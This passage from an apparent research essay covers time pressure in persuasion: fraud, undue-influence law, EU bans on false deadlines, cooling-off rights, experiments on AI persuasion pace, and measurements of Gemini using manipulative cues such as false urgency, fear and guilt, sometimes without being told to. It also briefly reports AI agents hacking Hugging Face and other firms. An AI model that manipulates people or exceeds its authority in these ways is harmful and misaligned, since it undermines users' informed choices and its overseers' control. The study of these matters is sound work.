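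Some victims also stay silent. Stajano and Wilson describe a man who lost £20,000 on blackened paper he believed were cancelled banknotes. The police told him that this fraud happens all the time but that few victims report it, because they would have to admit what they had meant to do with the money. The barman who took £50 from the till would have had a similar reason to keep quiet.

People who do come forward describe the event after learning that it was a fraud. A request for a quick reply that seemed ordinary at the time may look like pressure in retrospect, and it is less embarrassing to say "he gave me no time to think" than "I believed him". Jones and colleagues similarly point out that someone who answers a phishing email believing it is genuine isn't taking a risk as she sees it, and may seem reckless only with hindsight. Lyu and colleagues also warn that poor memory and under-reporting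 can distort surveys of victims.

Recordings of the original calls would remove the problem of hindsight, but only if they included the calls that failed. Employers who send simulated phishing emails to their staff can get closer to a fair test, because they know who received each message and who ignored it. They would still have to send the urgent and unhurried versions to randomly chosen groups, with the same supposed sender and threatened loss.

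## Laws that protect time to decide and what they achieved

A judge reviewing a hurried agreement, like an investigator interviewing fraud victims, knows that someone felt rushed and said yes but cannot tell what that person would have done with more time. Lawmakers have mostly avoided this question by banning particular ways of hurrying people, or by giving everyone extra time whether or not anyone hurried them.

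### Undue influence

Contract law lets people undo agreements obtained by *undue influence*. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the California judge Fleming describes such influence as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment".

In June 1964 the police arrested Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher, for homosexual activity, which was then a crime in California. After he was questioned and released on bail, the school superintendent and his principal came to his apartment. He had not slept for 40 hours. By his account, they said that they had his best interests at heart, that there was no time to consult a lawyer, and that the district would dismiss him and publicise the case if he did not resign immediately. He signed his resignation the day after his arrest. A court dismissed the charges in July, but the district refused to take him back.

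The appeal court found no case for duress, because the officials had a legal right, and even a duty, to start dismissal proceedings. It found no case for fraud either. But it did let Odorizzi pursue a claim of undue influence, which requires no false statement. Fleming listed seven features that tend to accompany excessive persuasion:

1. discussing the matter at an unusual or inappropriate time
2. completing it in an unusual place
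3. insisting on finishing at once
4. putting extreme emphasis on the bad consequences of delay
5. using several persuaders against one person
6. the absence of outside advisers for that person
7. saying that there is no time to consult financial advisers or lawyers

Someone who insists on finishing at once, or dwells on the danger of delay, is claiming a deadline. Someone who tells a person there is no time to call a lawyer is also opposing a pause. Nothing on the list concerns throughput, so it would not cover a persuader who simply talked too fast to follow.

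A stranger could check all seven features from a recording and a few facts about the meeting, without knowing what the persuaders intended or how the other person felt. They would still need some judgement, because "unusual" and "extreme" have no fixed meaning, and Fleming says only that "a number of" the features should occur together.

Fleming also describes how the officials could have behaved properly. They would have called Odorizzi into the office a day or two later, explained the charges they were considering and the option of resigning, and told him to consult anyone he liked and come back the next day. Fleming adds that Odorizzi would then never have resigned. This claim was untested, because the court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could go ahead and took Odorizzi's allegations as true. A lawyer might well have advised him to resign. The imagined meeting also leaves out the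 threat of publicity, so it differs from the real one in content as well as pace.

The older cases that Fleming cites offer a more useful test, which is whether the decision could have waited. In one, a man had been shot dead, and a day or two after his funeral four of his relatives persuaded his pregnant widow to give up her share of his estate. The judges observed that the matter could have waited weeks without harming anyone. Since the relatives gave no other explanation for their haste, the judges inferred that they had chosen that moment because she was in shock. The test separates these relatives from the lawyer who warns a client about Friday's deadline.

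A conversation that goes on too long can also put pressure on people. In another of the cases, an agent spent two hours persuading a woman in a hospital bed to give up her injury claims, and she signed to end the conversation.

Ruth would probably lose such a case. Although the salesman pressed her to sign that evening and talked her out of consulting her brother, he came alone, and she was neither ill nor exhausted. Fleming warns that a woman who regrets buying a dress on impulse cannot return it just because the saleswoman used her wiles. In principle, enough pressure on a person of ordinary strength can also be undue influence, but Fleming notes that few courts had released people from bargains made without misrepresentation.

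### Bans on false deadlines

Few people would sue over a boiler. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lets public authorities act against the seller instead. Item 7 of its Annex I, a list of practices that are always unfair, covers traders who falsely state that a product, or particular terms, will be available only for a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision. The British version, which the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) sets out in an open letter to businesses, refers to statements meant to "deprive consumers of sufficient opportunity or time to make an informed choice", so legislators identified the harm as the loss of time to think.

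The ban covers only false statements. Ruth's salesman breaks it if the price stays the same, but a firm does not break it by actually raising its price every evening to hurry customers. A separate rule against aggressive practices could apply even when the deadline is real, but an authority would have to show that the pressure was unfair.

In June 2026 Italy's competition authority, the AGCM (2026), fined the online furniture shop Deghi €2 million, about 1% of its 2024 turnover, over false discount deadlines. Deghi had shown countdown timers beside discounts, usually for thirty days. When a timer ran out, staff often entered new dates by hand and kept the same price and discount until the stock was gone. The AGCM found that this happened to between 20% and 30% of the products in 2025. Inspectors also found a message in which an employee suggested timers of no more than 48 hours "to trigger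 impatience".

Deghi argued that thirty days is not a "very limited time" and is plenty for comparing furniture. The AGCM replied that the problem was the false claim that the offer would end, and that a countdown combined with a shrinking stock figure could deprive shoppers of the time they needed. Deghi's argument is also weak because shoppers who arrive after the first day have less than thirty days, and those who arrive on the last evening have only a few hours.

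The company also reported that only 10–20% of each month's purchases under extended timers came in the last five days. If purchases were spread evenly, about 17% would fall in those days, so the figure provides no evidence of a last-minute rush. But the timers may have raised sales throughout the month, and Deghi offered no comparison with similar products that had no timer.

The AGCM did not need to settle this, because a practice can be unlawful if it is merely capable of distorting people's choices. That makes the ban easier to enforce, but a successful case provides little evidence of how much false deadlines affect people. The fine also covered misleading discounts. For one table, Deghi calculated the discount from €268.99, although the lowest price in the previous thirty days had been €76.93.

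A British case took much longer. The CMA began investigating the mattress firm Emma Sleep in 2022 and went to court in 2024. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the CMA's concerns included timers that restarted when a shopper refreshed the page or the time ran out. The CMA (2026) announced in May that Emma had admitted breaking the law with misleading timers. Emma also promised to stop advertising "limited time" deals when substantially similar ones would follow. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide such cases without a court and fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover.

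Enforcement changes what individual companies do. Deghi's timers stopped about five weeks after the AGCM opened its case. But other traders still use false urgency more than twenty years after the directive. SCL's *European Commission and consumer authority investigate Black Friday discounts* reports that 18% of 314 online traders used pressure selling, such as timers or claims of low stock. The European Commission (2026) considered more than half of these cases misleading.

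### Rights to cancel

Cooling-off periods let a person cancel an agreement within a set time without penalty, even if the seller told the truth and nobody can prove pressure. A 1970s US Federal Trade Commission rule gives buyers three business days to cancel most doorstep purchases of $25 or more. EU law gives consumers fourteen days for most purchases made online, by phone or on the doorstep, and the UK has kept the same period.

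In the search model, such a right turns an expiring offer back into an open one. Ruth can sign, look at the other firm's offer and cancel if it is better. This leaves her £650 better off on average, the same as with an open offer, compared with £500 if she signs and stops looking. She would cancel only half the time, so looking is still worthwhile if the nuisance of cancelling costs her less than £300.

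A right to cancel helps a buyer only if she keeps looking at her options after signing, and few people seem to use it. For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed sellers, who reported that buyers rarely cancelled. Sellers may not be the most reliable source, though they do know how many orders are cancelled.

Low use of the right to cancel has several possible explanations. Most buyers may be content with what they bought, and some sellers may have stopped using their worst tactics because customers could cancel. In either case, the law would be working well. But buyers may also not know about the right, put off using it, or avoid admitting a mistake. The cancellation rate alone doesn't show which of these explanations apply. A researcher would have to find out how many buyers would have refused if they had taken the same few days to decide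 before signing.

Salespeople have also learned to work around the rules. Cialdini describes companies that had customers fill in the order form themselves, because people tend to stand by commitments they have written down. A salesman can also hurry a customer by telling her that there is no harm in signing tonight because she has the right to cancel later.

### Holding suspicious payments

A right to cancel is useless against a fraudster, who will soon have disappeared with the money, so the extra time has to come before the payment. Since October 2024, UK law has let banks delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to contact the customer or someone else.

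Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, which came into force in July 2025, goes further. It is meant for people who refuse to believe they are dealing with a fraudster, even after their bank or family has warned them. The police can order banks to restrict such a person's transfers for up to thirty days at first, and can extend the order. These people have already had time to think, and often good advice, so the law protects their money by overriding their decision rather than by giving them more time to decide.

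Payment holds have a clear advantage over cancellation rights because the victim doesn't have to do anything. But their effect is hard to measure. Comparing UK fraud losses before and after October 2024 would not isolate it, because in the same month banks also became responsible for reimbursing many victims, which gave them new reasons to stop fraud in other ways. A better comparison would use payments just above and just below the level of suspicion at which a bank intervenes, since the customers making them should be otherwise similar. Even then, a hold usually comes with a call from the bank, so a customer who changes her mind may have responded to the warning rather than the delay.

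### Compulsory waits

The best evidence that a delay can change what people do comes from gun sales. In *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (2017), Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin studied US state laws that make buyers wait, typically a few days, before collecting a handgun. They examined every change to these laws since 1970, comparing states that changed them with states that did not. Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%, and gun suicides by between 7% and 11%, depending on the analysis.

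A 1994 federal law allowed a further test by temporarily imposing a five-day wait in states that had none. The researchers again found evidence of fewer homicides, but they had to separate the effect of the wait from that of the background checks on gun buyers that the law also required.

This evidence is only loosely relevant to persuasion. Nobody is trying to talk the gun buyer into anything, and a short delay may prevent a death because anger or despair has time to pass. A false belief doesn't fade in the same way. If Ruth believes the price of the boiler is about to rise, she will still believe it three days later unless she checks. But the study suggests that a wait imposed on everyone can work even when people don't use an optional right.

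Experiments on negotiation resemble manipulation more closely, because one person wants another to say yes. They usually use the *ultimatum game*, in which one player offers to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. In *Let Me Sleep on It* (2011), Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel report that people accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they answered at once, but 60% to 80% after a delay of about ten minutes.

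The pause therefore helped the person making the poor offer. Accepting still paid more than rejecting, so the players arguably made better decisions once their anger had cooled, but an evaluator who expected time to make people refuse would have predicted the opposite. The effect also varies with the setting. *Cooling Off in Negotiations*, a 2015 internet experiment by Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Roider and Patrick Schmitz, found that a 24-hour pause reduced rejections when people were dividing lottery tickets for large prizes, but not small amounts of cash. Neither experiment involved arguments that the second player could have checked during the pause.

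### What EU law says about manipulation by AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or is meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and the result must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so.

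The article doesn't mention time pressure, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the article don't discuss deadlines or urgency. The nearest entry is "temporal manipulation", which the guidelines list as an example of a subliminal technique. It refers to a system that alters people's perception of time and so causes impatience and dependence, which is different from a chatbot saying that an offer ends tonight.

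A false deadline could still fall under the ban, because the guidelines define deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. The guidelines also count dark patterns on online platforms as manipulative or deceptive when they are likely to cause significant harm.

Speed is harder to fit within the ban. According to the guidelines, lawful persuasion supports people's ability to evaluate information. Presenting more arguments than anyone has time to read undermines that ability. The ban can also cover influence that people notice but cannot resist, and techniques that a system has learned without anyone intending it to. An authority could use these passages to build a case against deliberate speed. But the guidelines also call for a narrow reading of the prohibitions, and they exclude merely incidental manipulative behaviour if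 the provider has taken suitable precautions.

The requirement of significant harm would exclude many ordinary sales. If a chatbot used a false deadline to sell Ruth the boiler, her average loss of £150 would probably be too small to qualify, although the number of people affected also counts. Consumer law has no such threshold, so the twenty-year-old ban on false time limits is the more obvious risk for a shop whose chatbot invents deadlines.

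The EU also has a Code of Practice for the most capable general-purpose models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can follow the Code or show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The Code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must assess, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. It emphasises conversations with several turns and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

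The Code's description also leaves out time pressure. The Code lists "rapid inference", a model's ability to produce output quickly, as a possible source of risk, but as an example of how a model can operate at scale. Under this description, a developer could test how far a model changes people's minds without recording how quickly it replied or whether it discouraged anyone from taking a break. The details may still develop. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of companies that signed the Code has discussed how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation.

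National authorities enforce Article 5 and can fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The most prominent cases so far don't concern persuasion. In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic within weeks, over AI agents that had hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and three other firms.

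Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Act generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, and the Commission's guidelines apply this exemption to manipulation as well. Developers may experiment with manipulative techniques at that stage, and scientists may study how people respond to deceptive AI, as long as they follow ethical standards and other applicable law. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

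## Experiments that changed an AI's pace

A chatbot's pace is easier to control than a salesman's, because nobody can make a salesman talk at exactly half his usual speed without changing anything else about him. An experimenter can make a chatbot wait before each reply, or write less, and then see whether it still changes people's minds.

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did both at once, and an AI that had beaten champion debaters lost its entire lead. This is the best evidence so far that throughput helps an AI persuade people, but it is much weaker evidence about why it helps.

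### The contest with human experts

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments included 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants who were the targets of persuasion. In the first three experiments, these participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The policies included raising the state pension age and keeping the monarchy. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The median conversation had six turns and took 14 minutes.

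The AI beat every group of humans. This table gives the shift in opinion that each group produced, in points, relative to people who had chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic:

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
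| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 17.2p, compared with 6.4p for the canvassers.

In the opinion experiments, the researchers instructed the AI models to argue with facts and evidence, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. They deliberately varied only one kind of time pressure, throughput, and only in the second experiment.

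### Slowing the AI down

In that experiment, the humans first got more help. Forty-three of the debaters returned, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and read its instructions. The tool also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved someone's opinion, and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer, but the debaters were only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could be due to chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 5.7).

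The researchers then held the AI to a human pace in some conversations. In the first experiment, the debaters had averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply, while the AI had averaged 294 words with a response latency of less than a second. In the constrained conversations, the AI had targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply.

Software can easily delay a reply, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. Some wrote too much and others too little. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave each model a new target every day:

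ℓ = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned data already collected. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the data. Its new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring its final average to the debaters' 51. The method aims to match the average and lets single replies vary. The constrained replies ended up averaging about 55 words.

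The constrained AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6), and 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained AI (2.8 to 5.5). Dropout rates differed between conditions, which can bias a comparison, but only 4.3% of participants dropped out after meeting their partner. Their opinions would have to be very unusual to produce a four-point gap.

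The platform also slowed the humans down. Nobody could paste text, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for an answer. A campaigner with a file of prepared text would reply in less than 95 seconds, and might close some of the gap that remained after coaching.

### What people had to read, and when

To estimate roughly how different these conversations were for the person being persuaded, we can assume a reading speed of 240 words per minute, or four words per second. Reading speeds vary, and many people skim.

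| For each reply | Debater | Constrained AI | Unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before it arrives | 95 s | 92 s | under 1 s |
| Words to read | 54 | 55 | 294 |
| Time to read them | 14 s | 14 s | 74 s |
| Waiting and reading combined | 109 s | 106 s | 74 s |

Someone talking to the unconstrained AI had more than five times as many words to absorb as someone talking to a debater, and about 35 seconds less to absorb them. For each minute a person spent waiting and reading, a debater delivered about 30 words and the AI delivered 240. Over six exchanges, the waits for a debater's replies add up to nine and a half minutes with nothing new to read.

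The number of claims matters more than the number of words because people have to weigh each claim. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained AI made about 12. If both sent six replies, people had roughly 12 seconds of waiting and reading time per claim with the unconstrained AI and 53 seconds with the constrained one.

But the fast AI did not impose a time limit. The conversation ended automatically only if someone was inactive for four minutes, so a person who finished reading after 74 seconds could have thought for well over two more minutes before answering. A reader can also go over a sentence twice, unlike someone listening to sped-up speech. The unconstrained AI removed a compulsory pause but still let people pause if they chose to. It is doubtful that people do so, given how rarely buyers seem to use a cooling-off period.

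People also may not have spent the compulsory pause thinking. It began after they had already replied to the previous argument. Some probably used it to come up with a better objection, while others looked at their phones.

### More information, or less time for each claim?

Hackenburg and colleagues believe the AI has an advantage because it writes faster and at greater length, which lets it present more facts and so change more minds.

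Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims per conversation (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasive effect between AI and human persuaders.

People also rated their partners afterwards. If the constraint works by removing information, it should mostly lower ratings of the information. Ratings of the strength of the partner's arguments and of how much people had learned each fell by about 11.8 points. Ratings of feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4, while people rated the constrained AI 7.5 points more human.

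The third is earlier and larger. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 language models. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the other person's moral values. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Differences in *information density*, the number of such claims per conversation, explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions and 75% among models that their developers had trained for general use.

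The 2025 figures don't apply directly to the slowed AI. At 0.30 points per claim, it should have lost 7.5 points by making 25 fewer claims, but it lost 4.2. This is consistent with each additional claim adding less than the one before. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), which studied persuasion between AI agents, similarly found that longer messages persuaded more, with diminishing returns for very long ones. Since a language model reading a message doesn't run short of time as a person does, this result slightly favours the view that extra content helps by itself.

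Alternatively, people may have had too little time to think of objections to each claim, as may happen with fast speech. A reader who sees six claims in one message may object to one and leave the other five unchallenged.

This explanation fits the same evidence nearly as well. A conversation with more claims leaves less time for each, so claims and persuasion would be correlated under either explanation. The ratings are ambiguous too, because a person who had no time to find the flaw in an argument would also call it strong, and might well feel she had learned a lot. The 2025 study assigned strategies at random, but not the number of claims. A model told to use evidence used more of it in each conversation, which gave people both more to learn and more to check.

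Other results in the 2026 study can also be read both ways. The AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue (at the 25th percentile) and 5.4 among those who knew more (at the 75th). Well-informed people have less to learn from a list of facts, but they can also think of objections faster, and either could explain the smaller lead. The lead was 8.7 points among people who began by disagreeing with the AI's position and 3.7 among those who already leaned towards it. People who disagree have more objections to suppress, but they also have more room to move towards the AI's position.

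One comparison is hard to explain by the number of claims alone. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of between four and five. The constrained AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive. On the logarithmic scale, going from 4.6 claims to 12 is nearly as big a step as going from 12 to 37, so it should have added about 3.6 points, well outside the confidence interval. Perhaps the debaters made up for having fewer facts by choosing better arguments or getting on better with people. Or perhaps 53 seconds per claim is already enough for most people to think it over, and extra time makes little difference. The second possibility fits the time explanation, but a calculation from group averages is weak evidence for it.

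Hackenburg and colleagues consider whether a fast AI leaves people less chance to think of objections, and cite a follow-up survey from September 2026 as evidence against this. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that opinions formed with little thought fade sooner than carefully considered ones, so if speed had merely overwhelmed people, the AI's effect should have faded especially fast. The follow-up took place about ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and five months after those in the third. By then, the effects had shrunk substantially for AI and human persuaders alike.

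This check is sensible but not decisive, partly because the researchers had not preregistered the survey. An opinion can also last without careful thought, since someone who accepts a false statistic and never hears it corrected may believe it for years. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, which likewise doesn't show that people had examined the opinions they kept.

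People may also simply take a long answer to be a good one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) report in *Worth the Wait?* that on a French website where visitors compare two anonymous models, an answer about 2.7 times as long as the other won roughly 14 percentage points more often. If length itself impresses people, they would have thought somewhat less of the AI for its short replies, whatever claims the replies contained and however long people had to consider them.

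The experiment can't show which explanation is right because delay and length changed together. To separate their effects, an experimenter would also need to test a 294-word reply after a 92-second wait and a 55-word reply at once. The finding also applies only to AI that argues from evidence. A tight word limit might have a smaller or larger effect on a model that relied on a moving story.

In the 2025 study, only 62% of the claims made by the most persuasive version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because when Hackenburg and colleagues told another model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims without becoming more persuasive. But if readers have 12 seconds for each claim and more than a third of the claims are false, they will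 probably miss many of the errors. Neither study reports whether slower delivery made people better at rejecting false claims.

### What a delay tells people

Slowing an AI down also changes how people perceive it. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people in the United States a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Some used it to create things, such as a slogan for a fictional company, and others used it to give advice, such as improving a reply to a friend who was thinking of becoming an artist. The assistant waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of each answer and then wrote at the same speed for everyone. It had no instructions to persuade anyone.

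| Delay | Thoughtful (1–7) | Useful (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.76 | 6.19 |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 | 6.44 |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 | no significant difference from the others |

The same model seemed more thoughtful when it was slower. The software created the delay by holding back an answer it had already begun to receive, but 31% of the 140 people who noticed a delay took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. A developer could add a pause to make a weak answer look considered, so slowness, like speed, can mislead people. However, the effect was small, and the delay did not change how much people trusted the information.

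Tan and colleagues dropped 63 people whose actual delays were more than 20% longer than intended. This is less worrying than dropping people who missed a deadline in the cooperation experiments, because a slow connection has little to do with how someone thinks.

Two of their other results are relevant to the constrained AI. Participants rated how hurried they had felt, and the delay made no significant difference to their ratings, so if fast replies deprive people of time to think, people may not notice. Only 5 of the 140 participants, all of whom had waited 9 seconds, described using the wait productively, for example by rereading the instructions or planning their next question. A 92-second wait leaves far more time for thought, and people whose opinions are under attack have more reason to use it, but the result suggests that not every idle second should be counted as deliberation.

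Longer waits don't always make people rate an answer more highly. Chen and colleagues studied delays caused by busy servers, which are unrelated to an answer's content. In 324,029 conversations on the French website, answers that took longer than usual for their length had no detectable advantage in visitors' votes. They estimate that the effect of doubling the time lies between a loss of 5.4 percentage points and a gain of 1.4. This is compatible with the results of Tan and colleagues, who delayed only the first word, whereas a busy server can slow down the whole answer. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people judged an algorithm's predictions to be less accurate when they were produced slowly, apparently because people thought prediction should be easy for a machine.

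People can also rate an answer lower when it arrives very fast. To save money, the website sometimes replayed a stored answer, which filled its side of the screen in a fraction of a second instead of appearing as the model wrote it. The choice of when to do this was close to random. Chen and colleagues found 265 stored texts that had received clear votes in both forms. The same texts won 57% of those votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters were also more likely to call the instant version superficial and incorrect.

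A persuader who shows someone a full page at once may therefore lose some of the benefit of higher throughput. But the visitors were choosing the better of two answers, often to short factual questions, and nobody measured whether they believed what they read. The replay also changed the speed, how gradually the text appeared and the time available for reading, all at the same time, so the researchers can't tell which change did the harm, as with the constrained AI.

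### Hurrying people who take an AI's advice

Another group of experiments hurried the person without changing the AI. They study *overreliance*, which means following an AI's advice when it is wrong. The questions have correct answers, so researchers can count mistakes, which they can't do in studies of political opinion. The two experiments described here predate the persuasion experiments and used simpler systems.

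For *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people to prescribe medicines for sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules, from which someone who took the time could work out the best medicine. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants under time pressure saw a 60-second countdown for each alien. It turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, but nothing happened if they kept going.

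In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with timers on in every other block. Among those who saw the AI's recommendation immediately, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The design was flawed because people who had worked with a timer kept working fast after it was removed, so they were also hurried in the blocks without timers.

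A second experiment corrected this by giving each of 316 people either timers throughout or none. This time, the timers significantly increased overreliance among people who saw the recommendation straight away (p = 0.008). If the habit that spoiled the first experiment carries over to conversation, a persuader who sets a fast pace at the beginning may not need to keep it up.

Following an AI more when short of time can be sensible. In the first experiment, the hurried people who saw the advice straight away took 39 seconds per alien instead of 48, and their accuracy score fell only from 0.74 to 0.72. Agreeing is a good shortcut when the AI is usually right, but it would be a bad one if the AI favored a particular answer for reasons other than accuracy.

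*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) tested less dependable advice. The researchers asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which unaided people do little better than chance. They chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Participants answered, saw the AI's opinion and could then change their answer. Each correct answer earned 50 cents, but participants in the hurried condition had to answer within 30 seconds to be paid.

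One group also read an explanation written by ChatGPT. The researchers had asked it to explain why the review deserved a particular label, and it could have argued for either one. These explanations resemble a persuader's case more than anything else in this research, because they support a conclusion chosen in advance. In this group, time pressure made people significantly less likely to correct their own mistakes when the AI was right, and significantly less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

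Hurry therefore made people worse at telling good advice from bad, rather than simply more obedient, just as fast speech made people worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones. The evidence is limited because the p-values are not corrected for the number of comparisons, and time pressure had less effect on people who saw no explanation. People also hurried more than they needed to. On average, they took about 30 seconds per review without a time limit and about 20 with one, though they could have used the extra ten seconds without losing any money.

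### Slowing people down on purpose

If hurrying makes people rely on bad advice, a designer might try to slow them down by adding a pause, a question or a requirement that they commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call such obstacles *positive friction*.

Tan and colleagues review studies in which well-framed delays helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice and rely less on AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Rastogi and others in which people with more time for a task stayed closer to their own knowledge and accepted the AI's suggestion less readily. But more friction isn't always better. In another study that Tan and colleagues describe, coloured highlights marked doubtful or disputed claims in a text. Readers kept skimming when there were too few highlights, and the highlights became a burden when there were too many.

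Asking people to answer before they see the AI's recommendation is the best-known kind of friction, and Zana Buçinca and colleagues had found that it reduced overreliance. The alien experiments tested it under time pressure. In the second, hurried people who had to answer first relied on bad advice less than hurried people who saw the recommendation at once (p = 0.04). They also took longer, and their overall accuracy was no better. One likely reason accuracy didn't improve is that people who have committed to an answer resist good advice too. Swaroop and colleagues mention this risk for experts, who may pay less attention to a recommendation after doing the work themselves.

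That trade may still be worth making for someone facing a persuader. If Ruth decides what she would pay for a boiler before the salesman arrives, she may turn down a fair offer, but she is harder to talk into a bad one. The experiments with aliens and hotel reviews don't show how well this works in a conversation, because the AI gave its advice once and never argued back.

A delay built into a chatbot can also discourage people from continuing the conversation. Chen and colleagues found that when a first answer took twice as long as usual, visitors were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of 23%. Nearly all of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In 4.4 million replies from everyday use of ChatGPT, slower answers also made people less likely to continue. Some of those who stopped may have left to think or look something up, but others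 may have given up before asking the question that would have exposed a weak claim.

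## How often AI systems use urgency, and what current tests record

In the experiments on pace, researchers set how fast an AI replied or how long people had to answer. A model might also hurry people without being told to. To learn how often that happens, researchers have to count the attempts in what models write to people. Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 3 Pro, and its list of tactics included false urgency.

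### What DeepMind counted

Akbulut and colleagues compared talking to Gemini with reading information cards in nine studies, which covered public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. They gave Gemini a hidden goal in every conversation, such as winning support for a policy. In about half of the conversations, they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the rest, they named no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

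The researchers then had an *LLM judge*, a language model that labels another model's transcripts, check the replies for eight "manipulative cues". These were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, pressure to conform, maligning an outside group, making people doubt their perception, making them doubt their environment, and false urgency or scarcity.

The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only a goal. At the 8.8% rate, a person who received five replies would have a 37% chance of seeing at least one cue, if the cues were spread randomly across replies.

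Urgency was at best the fourth most common cue in every condition, behind appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning an outside group. When Gemini had only a goal, urgency appeared in at most 8.8% of replies, and probably in far fewer.

These counts cover only the conversations about public policy, because the researchers had checked the judge's accuracy only on those. Urgency has little place in a conversation about whether to build a high-speed railway, but a deadline is more useful for promoting an investment, so the finance conversations might have contained more urgency.

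### More manipulation, similar results

The clearest measure of success is how many people changed sides after starting out opposed to the position that Gemini or the cards argued for. The counts that Akbulut and colleagues give work out as follows:

| Subject | Information cards | Gemini with only a goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
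| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the instructions to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with a cue but raised the share of people who changed sides by only 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The researchers compared the two sets of instructions on four outcomes for each of the three topics, including whether people would take actions such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The instructions to manipulate made a statistically significant difference in three of the twelve comparisons, and none of those three involved an action.

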